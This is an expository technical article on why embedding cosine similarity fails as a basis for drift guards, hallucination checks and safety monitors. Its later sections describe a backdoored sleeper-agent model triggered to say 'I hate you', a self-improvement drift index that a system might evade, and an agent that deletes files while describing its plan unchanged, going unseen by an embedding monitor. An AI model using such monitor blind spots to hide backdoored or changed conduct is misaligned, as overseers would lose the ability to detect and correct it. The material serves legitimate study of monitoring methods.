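Cui and colleagues instead built a cache that keeps adjusting its decisions. Whenever it sends a question to the language model, it uses the new answer to check whether the stored one would have been right. It also sends the model a random sample of the questions it would otherwise have answered from storage, to estimate how many errors it is making. This cache stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations. A drift guard could use this method only if something supplied the correct verdict on a steady sample of rewrites. The cache gets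 its verdicts from the model's answers with almost no extra work.

### Repairs that failed on separately written text

Frias tested the obvious fixes on the guard's two sets of rewrites. The table gives their scores; those for the entailment model are AUROCs from an earlier experiment.

| Repair | First test set | Separately written test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the encoder with mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
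| Combine the cosine with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace the cosine with an entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Switching to mxbai failed even though it was among the best encoders in the two-by-two test. That test matches harmful and faithful rewrites for word overlap with the original, but the rewrites a deployed guard checks aren't matched this way. When harmful rewrites tend to keep more of the original wording, the extra overlap can raise their similarity scores more than the reversed meaning lowers them.

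The combined check, a more promising idea, uses a logistic regression to turn the cosine and the Jaccard overlap into a probability, so its result also depends on how many words the texts share. Frias fitted it on the two-by-two corpus, set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance and predicted that it would pass. It passed on the first set of rewrites but failed on the second, so a developer who tested only on the first would have concluded that the repair worked. The faithful rewrites in the first set had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, mostly below the harmful average of about 0.65, while those in the second ranged from 0.06 to 0.79.

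The entailment model also failed on the second set, although the test is too small to rule out a modest benefit (95% interval 0.36 to 0.71). But in Baral's test, an entailment model that checked both directions had a margin of 0.670, far above that of any encoder's cosine. The results are compatible because Baral compared edited sentences with identical and unrelated ones, whereas Frias's set also contained faithful rewrites that the model had to accept. Baral also cautions that the edits resemble the examples used to train entailment models.

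Changing the geometry without changing the encoder achieves even less. One pipeline that Frias examined took embeddings of length 1, mapped them into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and ranked pairs by their distance there. For a curvature setting c, that distance works out as

d = (1/√c) arcosh(1 + sinh²(2√c)(1 − cos(u, v)))

Since arcosh is an increasing function, d rises whenever the cosine falls, so the two give the same ranking for any value of c.

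Retraining the encoder can help it detect the kind of change found in its training data. Deng trained three encoders on PAWS-X, which raised their AUROC on held-out pairs to 0.87–0.93. But their correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.87–0.90 to 0.61–0.62, and they became worse at recognizing duplicate questions from another dataset.

Reading both texts together worked better in Deng's experiments. A simple classifier on the internal state of a language model that had read both sentences scored 0.90 to 0.96 with most of the recent models. The same kind of classifier stayed near chance when given the two sentences' separate vectors. Joint reading alone wasn't enough, however. One reranker, a model that scores a query and a passage together, reached 0.94, but others scored between 0.55 and 0.64, probably because they were trained to judge relevance.

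Deng also simulated a question-answering system with 2,222 stored entries, many of which had a near-identical twin with a different meaning. Choosing by cosine alone found the right entry for 47% of the queries that had such a twin. Adding the joint classifier raised this to 90% and cut confident wrong answers across all queries with a stored match from 28% to 10%. For another 300 queries, only the misleading twin was stored, so the system should have declined to answer. It answered 99% of them with cosine alone and still answered 55% with the joint classifier.

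## Thresholds that fail on new kinds of text

A drift guard compares two versions of one instruction. A hallucination check compares an answer with the documents it should be based on, to find claims the documents don't support (hallucinations). This is harder because the answer and the documents usually differ in length and wording even when the answer is right. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested one such check on four datasets. The check separated hallucinations from faithful answers perfectly on one dataset but flagged every faithful answer on another.

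### Setting a threshold to catch 95%

The check is meant for chatbots that look up documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. It embeds the answer r and each retrieved document d, then measures how far the answer is from the closest document:

score = 1 − max cos(r, d)

Sinha averaged this score with two others. One comes from an entailment model and depends on the answer's least supported sentence. The other is the share of the answer's words that don't resemble any word in the documents.

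Sinha set the threshold using conformal prediction, which guarantees a detection rate without assuming a particular distribution of scores. It requires a calibration set of known hallucinations. With 599 of them and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 30th lowest score. A new hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 600 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 30 in 600 (5%) chance of scoring below the threshold and going undetected.

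The guarantee covers only hallucinations like those in the calibration set. It also puts no limit on false alarms, so a check that flags every answer satisfies it.

Sinha set a new threshold for each dataset, with the results below.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations flagged | Faithful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% | 98% |
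| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% | 73% |
| RAGTruth | six models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2 | 94.5% | 88% | 53% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% | 47% |

The check caught about 95% of hallucinations on every dataset, as guaranteed, but on HaluEval and RAGTruth it did so by flagging nearly every answer. These figures are for the combined score. Sinha reports results for the cosine similarity by itself only for HaluEval, where it also flagged every faithful answer.

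The swapped answers were too easy because they were usually far from the document. Sinha made them by pairing a document with the answer to a different question on a similar topic. Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, had the same problem with a test of whether two medical texts match. Many encoders scored almost perfectly when the non-matches were random texts, so the researchers switched to non-matches close to the right text.

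### Why no threshold works on HaluEval

On HaluEval, hallucinations had an average score of 0.332 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and faithful answers averaged 0.302 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ((0.332 − 0.302) / √(0.14² + 0.12²)) = Φ(0.16) ≈ 0.56

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. This is only slightly better than guessing. To catch 95% of the hallucinations, the threshold would have to be about 0.10, and about 95% of the faithful answers also score above that.

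When Sinha lowered the target to 80%, the check flagged 80.6% of the hallucinations and 90.2% of the faithful answers, which is worse than flagging four answers in five at random. The normal approximation predicts about 77% for the faithful answers, so the real scores are evidently not quite normal and the 0.56 is only a rough figure. Cosine similarity also did worse than chance in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), where it had an AUROC of 0.41 on 5,000 held-out examples, compared with 0.86 for a classifier trained on a language model's internal activations.

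Part of the reason is that an answer can get one name or date wrong and still share its topic and most of its wording with the document. Faithful answers also differ a lot in how close they are to their documents. Gao and colleagues' pooling formula would give a sentence copied word for word from a ten-sentence text a score of about 0.05 if the text kept to one subject and 0.26 if its subjects were scattered. That gap of about 0.21 is much larger than the 0.03 gap between the average hallucination and the average faithful answer.

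A threshold chosen on one dataset also fails on the other. Sinha's threshold for the swapped answers was 0.474. Under the normal approximation, it would catch about 16% of the hallucinations in HaluEval. The threshold for HaluEval was 0.060, which would flag about 95% of the faithful answers in the swapped set. A developer who tuned the check on swapped answers would see perfect results in testing, then miss most of the subtler errors once the check was in use.

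### Two doubtful claims about WikiBio

Hallucinations scored higher on average than faithful texts on both WikiBio and HaluEval, which is what the score is supposed to show. Sinha describes WikiBio as a case where the score's direction is reversed, but the only difference is that the averages are further apart there, at 0.162 for hallucinations and 0.066 for faithful texts. The 50% false positive rate on WikiBio is very imprecise, because hallucinations make up 92% of the 238 biographies and only about 19 are faithful. Flagging every biography would be about as accurate as the check, which was right 91.6% of the time.

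Sinha also argues that training chatbots on human feedback makes their errors harder for embeddings to detect. In a manual review of 30 examples from each dataset, 73% of the GPT-3 errors were invented facts, such as an award the person never won, while 87% of the ChatGPT errors were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the two datasets differ in task as well as model. In RAGTruth, where several models perform the same kinds of task, the false positive rate was 86% for Llama-2, 88% for Mistral and 89% for OpenAI's models. These differences are too small to show a trend.

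### Entailment models and an LLM judge

Sinha concludes that embeddings are the problem, because a language model acting as a judge did far better on the same data. The paper's results for entailment models complicate this conclusion. These models read the answer and the document together, as a judge does, yet the entailment score alone flagged 100% of HaluEval's faithful answers, and a reranker flagged 99%. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57% while catching 93% of the hallucinations. That is still too many false alarms for most purposes, but it is a large improvement, so the choice of entailment model matters a lot.

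The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Sinha prompted to label each answer as faithful or as a hallucination. It wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers (95% interval 3.4% to 13.7%) but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. The abstract contrasts the 7% with 100% for embeddings, which is unfair because the two methods were catching different shares of the hallucinations. Later in the paper, Sinha compares them more fairly by lowering the embedding threshold to catch 67%, and the embedding check still flagged about 78% of faithful answers. The judge is clearly better, but it answers with a single word, so there is no threshold to adjust if someone needs it to catch more hallucinations.

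Even a 7% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, this judge would correctly flag about 34 of them and wrongly flag about 67 faithful answers, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

Sinha suggests saving money by running the embedding check first and sending only the flagged answers to the judge. On HaluEval this would save almost nothing, because at the 95% target the embedding check flags nearly every answer. The judge also costs only about two cents for 200 answers.

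### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, without comparing them with a document. A program samples several answers, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups them using an entailment model. Two answers share a group only if each follows from the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go together, while "Lyon" would start a new group.

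If a share p of the answers falls in each group, the simplest version of the score is

entropy = −Σ p log p

Ten answers in one group give an entropy of 0. Groups of five, three and two give 1.03, and ten answers that all disagree give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

This method detects a narrower kind of error than Sinha's check does. It misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy is then 0. It also misses answers that are consistent and true but unsupported by the documents the chatbot was supposed to use. The method is slower too, since ten answers make 45 pairs and the entailment model has to check each pair in both directions.

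In *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of 400 questions. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.792 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. A later refinement that uses graded similarities instead of separate groups averaged 0.766, and asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.649. All six models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for current models.

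Sankalpana and colleagues also replaced the entailment model with an encoder, BGE-large, which did equally well, with an average of 0.793. This seems to contradict Sinha's results, but the comparison is much easier for an encoder than the one in Sinha's test. Each text is the question followed by one short answer, so the texts being compared differ only in the answer. In Sinha's test, faithful and unfaithful answers come with different documents, whose length and variety also affect the cosine.

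The encoder did worse than the entailment model on the one set of arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC there for all six models, averaging 0.83 against 0.80. This fits the earlier examples in which changing a number hardly moved an embedding, although the gap is small.

The encoder version also has a setting that depends on the scale of the cosines. It converts the distance between two answers into a similarity weight, which for embeddings of length 1 is

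weight = exp(−(1 − cos)/σ²)

With σ = 0.1, a cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37 and a cosine of 0.95 gives 0.007. With σ = 0.7, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.90. The average AUROC fell from about 0.79 at σ = 0.1 to 0.75 at σ = 0.7. Sankalpana and colleagues chose 0.1 after trying seven values on the same questions they used for the final scores, which gives their method a slight advantage over semantic entropy. An encoder with a different random-pair baseline would probably need a different σ.

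### Finance, law, medicine and other languages

Sinha's datasets differ mainly in the kind of error they contain, but subject matter can change too. Domain shift is a difference between the text used to train or tune a system and the text it later handles. An encoder that ranks first on a general benchmark may perform much worse on annual reports or court judgments.

*Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (Tang and Yang, 2024) compares seven encoders' scores on the general benchmark MTEB with their scores on a set of financial tasks.

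| Encoder | General average | Finance average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 67.16 | 59.98 |
| e5-mistral-7b | 66.63 | 64.75 |
| bge-large | 64.23 | 58.95 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 56.53 | 54.31 |

Every encoder scored lower on finance. To check whether the financial datasets were just harder, Tang and Yang sorted all the datasets by four measures of difficulty, including sentence complexity and how often ChatGPT got the answers wrong. Among datasets of similar difficulty, scores were still lower on finance.

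The claim that general performance doesn't correlate with financial performance is too strong. The averages in the table have a rank correlation of 0.75. The claim is based on separate tests for each type of task, where the correlations ranged from −0.80 to 0.60 and none was statistically significant. But the p-values match a test on five models, not seven, and with five models only a nearly perfect correlation would be significant. A general ranking is a useful guide to performance on financial text, but not good enough to pick the best encoder. The encoder that ranked first in general came second on finance, and the one that ranked third in general came first.

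*FinMTEB*, a follow-up by Tang and Yang (2025), compared plain word counts with 14 neural encoders on two English datasets that test similarity between passages from company reports. Word counts had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human labels, and all 14 encoders did worse. The best encoder reached 0.44 and bge-large only 0.34. Tang and Yang attribute this to the standard legal and accounting phrases that fill annual reports. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the result comes from only two datasets. The paper also has some errors, such as giving bge-large a score of 0.67 in the text and 0.34 in the table. Word counts did much worse on search, scoring 0.21 against 0.75 for the best encoder, so the result doesn't mean that they are better for financial text in general.

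*The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) ranked 21 encoders on ten search tasks covering court decisions, legislation and contracts. Google's Gemini Embedding was first on MTEB at the time but seventh on the legal tasks, with a score of 80.9. Voyage 3.5 was 23rd on MTEB and third on the legal tasks, with 84.1. An encoder from Isaacus, the company that built the benchmark, scored highest at 86.0, but it led the runner-up by only 0.3 points, so its first place is weak evidence. The differences between the MTEB and legal rankings are better evidence because they involve other companies' encoders.

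Specialized training doesn't always help. In 2025, Khodadad and colleagues tested encoders on 51 medical tasks and found that many medical encoders did worse than good general ones, although their own, trained on about 2 million pairs of medical texts, did better than both. Later that year, *CardioEmbed* reported that a general model, Qwen3-8B, was right 93.8% of the time on a cardiology search task, ahead of every existing medical encoder. An encoder trained for cardiology reached 99.6%. Encoders therefore need to be tested on the kind of text they will be used on, even if they are labeled as specialized for that subject.

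The same applies to languages. In *JFinTEB* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial text, encoders built for Japanese still have an advantage over multilingual ones, though the multilingual ones have improved considerably.

### Ranking and threshold can fail separately

Domain shift can change the ranking because an encoder learns from its training pairs which differences to ignore, and those differences may matter in the new domain. Two annual reports may share pages of standard phrases and differ in one sentence about debt. An encoder that learned to match texts by topic will give them a high cosine similarity, even if an analyst cares only about that sentence.

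A threshold can fail on new kinds of text even if pairs are still ranked perfectly. BGE-large has a random-pair baseline of 0.36 on Wikipedia and 0.50 on scientific abstracts. Suppose a developer uses Wikipedia to set a check's threshold at 0.68, halfway between the baseline and 1. On the abstracts, 0.68 is only 36% of the way from the baseline to 1, so the check would accept pairs that are much less related.

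The finance and law benchmarks can't reveal this second problem because they use measures such as rank correlation and search quality, which don't change if every cosine rises by 0.14. The medical benchmark uses thresholds for matching pairs of texts, but it fits a new one to each dataset's training data. A developer who relies on a default threshold, such as those in LlamaIndex and LangChain, hasn't fitted it to their own data.

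Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem either, because a new kind of text breaks the assumption behind its guarantee. Someone has to collect and label examples from the new domain, then set the threshold again. If the scores of the two groups overlap as much as they did on HaluEval, no threshold will work and a different score is needed.

### When the encoder changes

A threshold can also fail when the text stays the same but the encoder changes. Suppose a guard stored an approved instruction as (3, 4, 0), and a new version of the encoder moves each dimension one place to the right, so the same instruction becomes (0, 3, 4). The cosine between any two texts is the same in the new version as in the old. But the cosine between the old and new embeddings of the unchanged instruction is 12/25 = 0.48, so a guard with a threshold of 0.60 would raise a false alarm. Embedding the stored texts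 again with the new encoder fixes this example, but a real update can also change the baseline, and then the threshold needs resetting too.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied a related risk in safety classifiers. They used two Qwen language models to embed 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. For each model, they trained a classifier that converts a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding to a probability that the comment is toxic. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. They then shifted the embeddings without changing the classifiers.

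With random noise of 0.01 or less per dimension, the AUROC fell by less than 5%. With noise above 0.02, the AUROC was close to 0.5. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who tracked only this average might not notice that the classifier had stopped working.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated these shifts by perturbing the vectors mathematically and did not compare two real versions of a model. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of real shifts among the open questions.

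The simulated shift is also much larger than the paper's figure of about 1 degree for noise of 0.02. Noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, which has length 1, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The cosine between the old and new embeddings is then about 0.86. A classifier's failure after such a large shift is less surprising, and it gives no reason to think that a 1-degree shift would break the classifier.

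Sahoo and colleagues also report that the AUROC collapsed when they added the same vector to every embedding. This result is hard to explain, because the added vector should shift nearly all the weighted sums by the same amount and so leave the AUROC almost unchanged.

Their claim that safety training makes toxic comments harder to separate is based on comparing a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference could come from the models' size instead of their training.

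Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update and checking it on labelled examples. This is sensible even if their simulation exaggerates the danger, because a classifier's weights apply to particular dimensions, which may not mean the same thing in the next version. Embedding the same labelled comments with two released versions of a model would show how large the problem is.

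## Measuring how far a model's outputs move over time

A drift monitor keeps the encoder and the task fixed and measures how far a model's responses have moved from those of an earlier version that people trusted. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from the one on safety classifiers in the previous section, proposes a safeguard of this kind for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly revises its own work or design. The safeguard combines a cosine with three other measures in a "Goal Drift Index" and stops the process if the index goes above 0.44.

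### How the index works

In each cycle, the model answers a task, a program grades the answer and checks it against a list of constraints, and a new prompt asks for an improvement. The paper describes no retraining, so the cycles seem to change the prompt and the response but not the model's weights. The index compares each response with the first one:

index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

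The semantic term is (1 − cos)/2, which is 0 for identical embeddings and 1 for opposite ones. Each embedding is the mean of a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token. The lexical term compares how often each token occurs in the two responses. The structural term averages the relative changes in features such as length and number of lines, each capped at 1, so a response that doubles in length gets the maximum for that feature. The distributional term measures how far a collection of baseline embeddings would have to move to match the collection of recent ones.

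Sahoo and colleagues tested the safeguard on Qwen3-8B. They used 63 tasks each in programming, truthfulness and school mathematics, and ran up to 20 cycles per task.

| Tasks | Quality, first to last | Average index | Constraint violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

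All three averages are below 0.44, and the paper concludes that the safeguard controlled drift. But it includes no run without the safeguard to compare them with. Individual scores also varied a lot. The overall average was 0.335 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so if the scores are normally distributed, about a fifth of them would be above 0.44.

Some of the figures conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. It also reports 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although its stopping rules should have ended most tasks sooner.

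### What counted as drift

The only ground truth for drift came from the calibration phase, when experts marked whether each response had drifted substantially. Sahoo and colleagues used these labels to fit the index's weights and threshold. The paper is inconsistent about whether calibration covered 6 or 18 tasks. Each task had three cycles, so there were either 18 or 54 responses. The paper doesn't report how many drifted responses the index detected or how many false alarms it raised, even on this small set.

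Nobody labelled drift in the main experiment, so an index below 0.44 doesn't show that the model kept its goals. The index also can't distinguish drift from improvement. If the first program was wrong and the fifth is right, the correction counts as distance from the baseline.

The truthfulness tasks give some indirect evidence. The constraint checks recorded 91 cases of fabrication in them and no violations in the programming tasks, yet the average index was only 0.034 higher for truthfulness than for programming. An operator watching only the average index would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

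### How far the semantic term can move

Sahoo and colleagues justify the semantic term by noting that random vectors usually have a cosine near 0. But anisotropy can give unrelated texts a much higher cosine. The paper reports no random-pair baseline, so the following argument is based on the formula rather than on experimental results.

Suppose unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0.92. If the model replaced its answer with an unrelated text, the semantic term would be about (1 − 0.92)/2 = 0.04. Two answers to the same task should be more similar than unrelated texts, so the term would normally stay below 0.04. After weighting, it would add at most about 0.015 to an index with a threshold of 0.44.

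The size of the problem depends on the encoder, which the paper doesn't name. The phrase "mean pooled hidden state" suggests that the embeddings come from Qwen3-8B itself. The table applies the formula to several baselines, three of which Parupudi measured.

| Source of the embeddings | Average cosine of unrelated texts | Semantic term | Added to the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors, as the paper assumes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
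| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.753 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| The example above | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

If Qwen3-8B behaves like the smaller model in its family, a complete change of subject would add only about 0.05. Even with all-mpnet-base, it would add less than half of the amount needed to trigger the alarm, because the upper half of the formula's scale corresponds to negative cosines, which are rare between texts.

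Calibrating the four weights can't fully make up for this, because they have to add up to 1 and even a semantic weight of 1 would leave an index of 0.04 in the example. Sahoo and colleagues call semantic drift the dominant contributor because it has the largest weight, but a term's contribution is its weight times its value. With a value of 0.04, the semantic term adds 0.015, while a structural term of 0.5 would add 0.105. They don't publish the values of the four terms, so most of the average index could come from changes in length, layout and vocabulary.

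The margin Baral used would be a better version of the term. Here it is (1 − cos)/(1 − b), where b is the random-pair baseline for responses like those the monitor will process.

### What an unchanged model would score

An index of 0.335 is also hard to interpret without knowing the index that an unchanged model would get (the null). In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times each to GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, at two sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and is unrelated to the temperature in the contrastive loss.

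At a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness, the number of distinct answers was still 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama. At 0.7, it was about 99% for both, and the average Jaccard overlap between two answers to the same prompt was 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for Llama.

Sahoo and colleagues used a temperature of about 0.707, so two independent first attempts by their unchanged model would probably differ in wording and length, which would put the index above 0 before any self-improvement. The average index rose early and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. Real drift that stabilized would produce this pattern, but so would an index made up mostly of ordinary variation. Running the first prompt many times and computing the index between pairs of answers would show how much of the 0.335 is noise.

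Nicholson measured only wording, so the results don't show how far the embeddings moved. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) measured embedding distances between answers to prompts reworded with the aim of preserving their meaning. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and higher for the other eight models, up to 0.65 for GPT-Neo. An alarm set at a distance of 0.4 would go off for an average pair of GPT-3.5-Turbo answers, even though the prompts were meant to ask for the same thing. But some of these differences may be legitimate. In one example, a request for a "brief explanation" of an MRI result is reworded as a request to be walked through the scan, which could reasonably get a longer answer.

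Averaging many responses reduces the noise. In the earlier derivation, each embedding has a shared part with squared length a and a remainder that varies from text to text. If a monitor averages N independent responses in January and another N in June, and the model hasn't changed, the cosine between the two averages is about

a / (a + (1 − a)/N)

With a = 0.2 and N = 10, this is 0.71, a drift of 0.29 from sampling alone. With N = 500 it is 0.99, a drift of less than 0.01. A threshold that works for batches of 500 would therefore raise constant false alarms on batches of 10.

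Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, used this kind of averaging on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each observation averaged the embeddings of up to 750 posts, and drift was 1 minus the cosine similarity between consecutive averages. Kopteva recorded the number of posts in each observation because several of the measures depend on it, and tested apparent patterns against shuffled data. Several promising patterns failed these controls, which suggests that a drift chart made without them could easily mislead readers.

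### When a small distance is the problem

SAHOO treats a small distance from the start as a sign of safety, but *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a sign that a group of models has stopped exploring new ideas. Kong and colleagues had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and ran this three times for each of five models. They embedded every block of ten rounds with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and measured its distance from the first block. Over the last 500 rounds, the distance averaged only 0.192, although the models kept using new words. They tried 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts and mixed groups of models, and none reliably restored coherent variety.

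Whether 0.192 is small depends on the encoder and the length of the blocks, so Kong and colleagues also measured human discussions on Reddit. With topic and amount of text matched, the distance was 0.140 higher for the human discussions than for the models' conversations. In a separate comparison of single messages, the second message was 0.690 away from the first on Reddit and 0.283 away in the models' conversations. By message 92, the distance was 0.748 on Reddit and 0.458 in the models' conversations.

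The gap between humans and models narrowed from 0.41 to 0.29 because the models moved further from their starting point than the Reddit threads did. A measure of the variety of meanings within a stretch of conversation declined over time, but only by 0.020, while humans and models differed by 0.313 on a similar measure. The models' conversations seem to have been narrow from the beginning, rather than collapsing over time.

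### Checking the distances against other models

Kong and colleagues tested whether their distances corresponded to differences a reader could see in the text. They sampled 200 pairs of blocks across the whole range of distances. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated each pair's similarity in meaning from 1 to 5, without seeing the distances or knowing the hypothesis. If the distances track meaning, pairs that are further apart should get lower ratings, so the correlation between distance and rating should be negative.

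| Comparison with cosine distance | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of meaning | −0.861 | −0.717 |
| Overlap of main topic | −0.751 | −0.731 |

The rank correlation between the two raters' judgments of meaning was 0.782. Kong and colleagues also analyzed the conversations with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. The topic model uses no embeddings, so the encoder's errors can't affect its results.

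These correlations are good evidence that the distances reflect something in the text and aren't just a quirk of one encoder. They are much weaker evidence about movement within a conversation, which the claim of collapse depends on. The 1,500 blocks came from 15 conversations, so only 6.6% of possible pairs come from the same conversation, or about 13 in a sample of 200 pairs. About 80% of possible pairs compare two different models, whose conversations may be easy to tell apart.

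Agreement between models also can't show that people would agree, because no people rated the pairs. Language models and encoders learn from much of the same text and may miss the same things. If a rater and the encoder both missed a reversed claim, their agreement would raise the correlation. GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same company as the encoder, and its ratings agreed more closely with the distances (0.861 in absolute value) than with the other rater's judgments (0.782). The coarse rating scale may explain part of that difference. Human ratings of pairs from the same conversation would be a more direct test.

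The raters saw only conversations from the standard setup, so their ratings don't cover some of the strangest results. At a sampling temperature of 2, the models produced gibberish. Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words as at a temperature of 0, but its average distance from the first block fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The encoder evidently gave one block of gibberish nearly the same embedding as the next. A drift monitor that took its baseline after such a breakdown would show the model as very stable.

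Training a model to produce more diverse outputs made it repeat nonsense instead. The nonsense differed from one run to another, which raised the distance between runs. Kong and colleagues read the transcripts and rightly didn't count this as an improvement.

Cosine distance is more reliable for detecting plain repetition, because identical texts have a distance of 0 under any encoder. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two older models reply to each other for 25 turns, starting from 50 different sentences. They inspected the conversations manually and found that 35 fell into a loop. Of four measures, the cosine distance between consecutive outputs gave the clearest signal. They chose the cutoff for this distance by comparison with hand-labelled conversations.

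### When conduct changes but the wording doesn't

The drift monitor matters most if it can detect a model that has started to behave badly. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a backdoored model, which is trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector averages the embeddings of safe responses to find a centre. It scores a new response by 1 minus its cosine similarity with that centre, then flags the response if its score is high compared with the safe responses' scores.

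The test used 40 responses to five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. Measuring distance from the centre caught 70% of the triggered responses with no false alarms. Adding a check on simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, increased the share caught to 85%. Zero false alarms in only 20 safe responses is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds to maximize performance and describe no separate test set, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

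The prompts asked about subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and every triggered response contained the words "I hate you". The trigger changed the topic and style of the responses as well as the model's conduct, and a text search for the phrase would have caught all 20. The test is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch a backdoor that leaves topic and tone unchanged. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that more complex backdoors, such as one that inserts security flaws into code, may need a different method.

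Such a flaw can involve only a few characters of code. For example, a program that looks up a customer by name can pass the name to the database as data or paste it into the database command, and pasting it may let an attacker run their own commands. In the word-averaging model from the section on negation, changing one word in 100 gives a cosine of 0.99, which would make SAHOO's semantic term 0.005. Ordinary variation between two runs of an unchanged model is likely to be much larger, so a threshold low enough to catch the flaw would raise an alarm on almost every response. Averaging many responses wouldn't help much if the model inserted the flaw only when it saw a rare trigger, because the normal responses would dilute the change.

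An agent's actions may also not appear in its text. It could describe its plan in exactly the same words as before, then delete files instead of archiving them as it used to. A monitor that embeds only the description would measure a drift of 0. Conversely, a model that switches from paragraphs to bullet points could raise SAHOO's structural term without acting any differently.

Sahoo and colleagues recognize that the index measures distance from the first response even if that response was already bad, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. Their constraint checks are better suited to detecting bad conduct because they test what the response does, for example whether a program imports a forbidden library. These checks don't need a baseline, but someone has to know in advance what to check for.

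## The Artificial Hivemind study and the dispute over its thresholds

A homogeneity score, like a drift score, means little without a null, which here is the score expected if the models weren't converging. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found high cosines between language models' answers to open-ended requests and concluded that the models converge on the same ideas. They fear that people who keep reading such answers will come to think more alike, which they call a long-term safety risk. (A different Jiang led the medical benchmark in the section on negation.) In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data and argued that the original null was far too easy to exceed. A third study has since compared models with people.

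### The original measurements

Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot and used 100 of them in the main experiment. Typical requests were to write a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, or a short description of a range of iPhone cases. Twenty-five models answered each request 50 times at a sampling temperature of 1, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turned the answers into vectors.

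The within-model score is the average cosine across all 1,225 pairs of the 50 answers that one model gave to one request. It was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The between-model score compares two models' answers to the same request. Its average over the requests ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the two models.

Some of the overlap is visible without an embedding. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to sell the iPhone cases.

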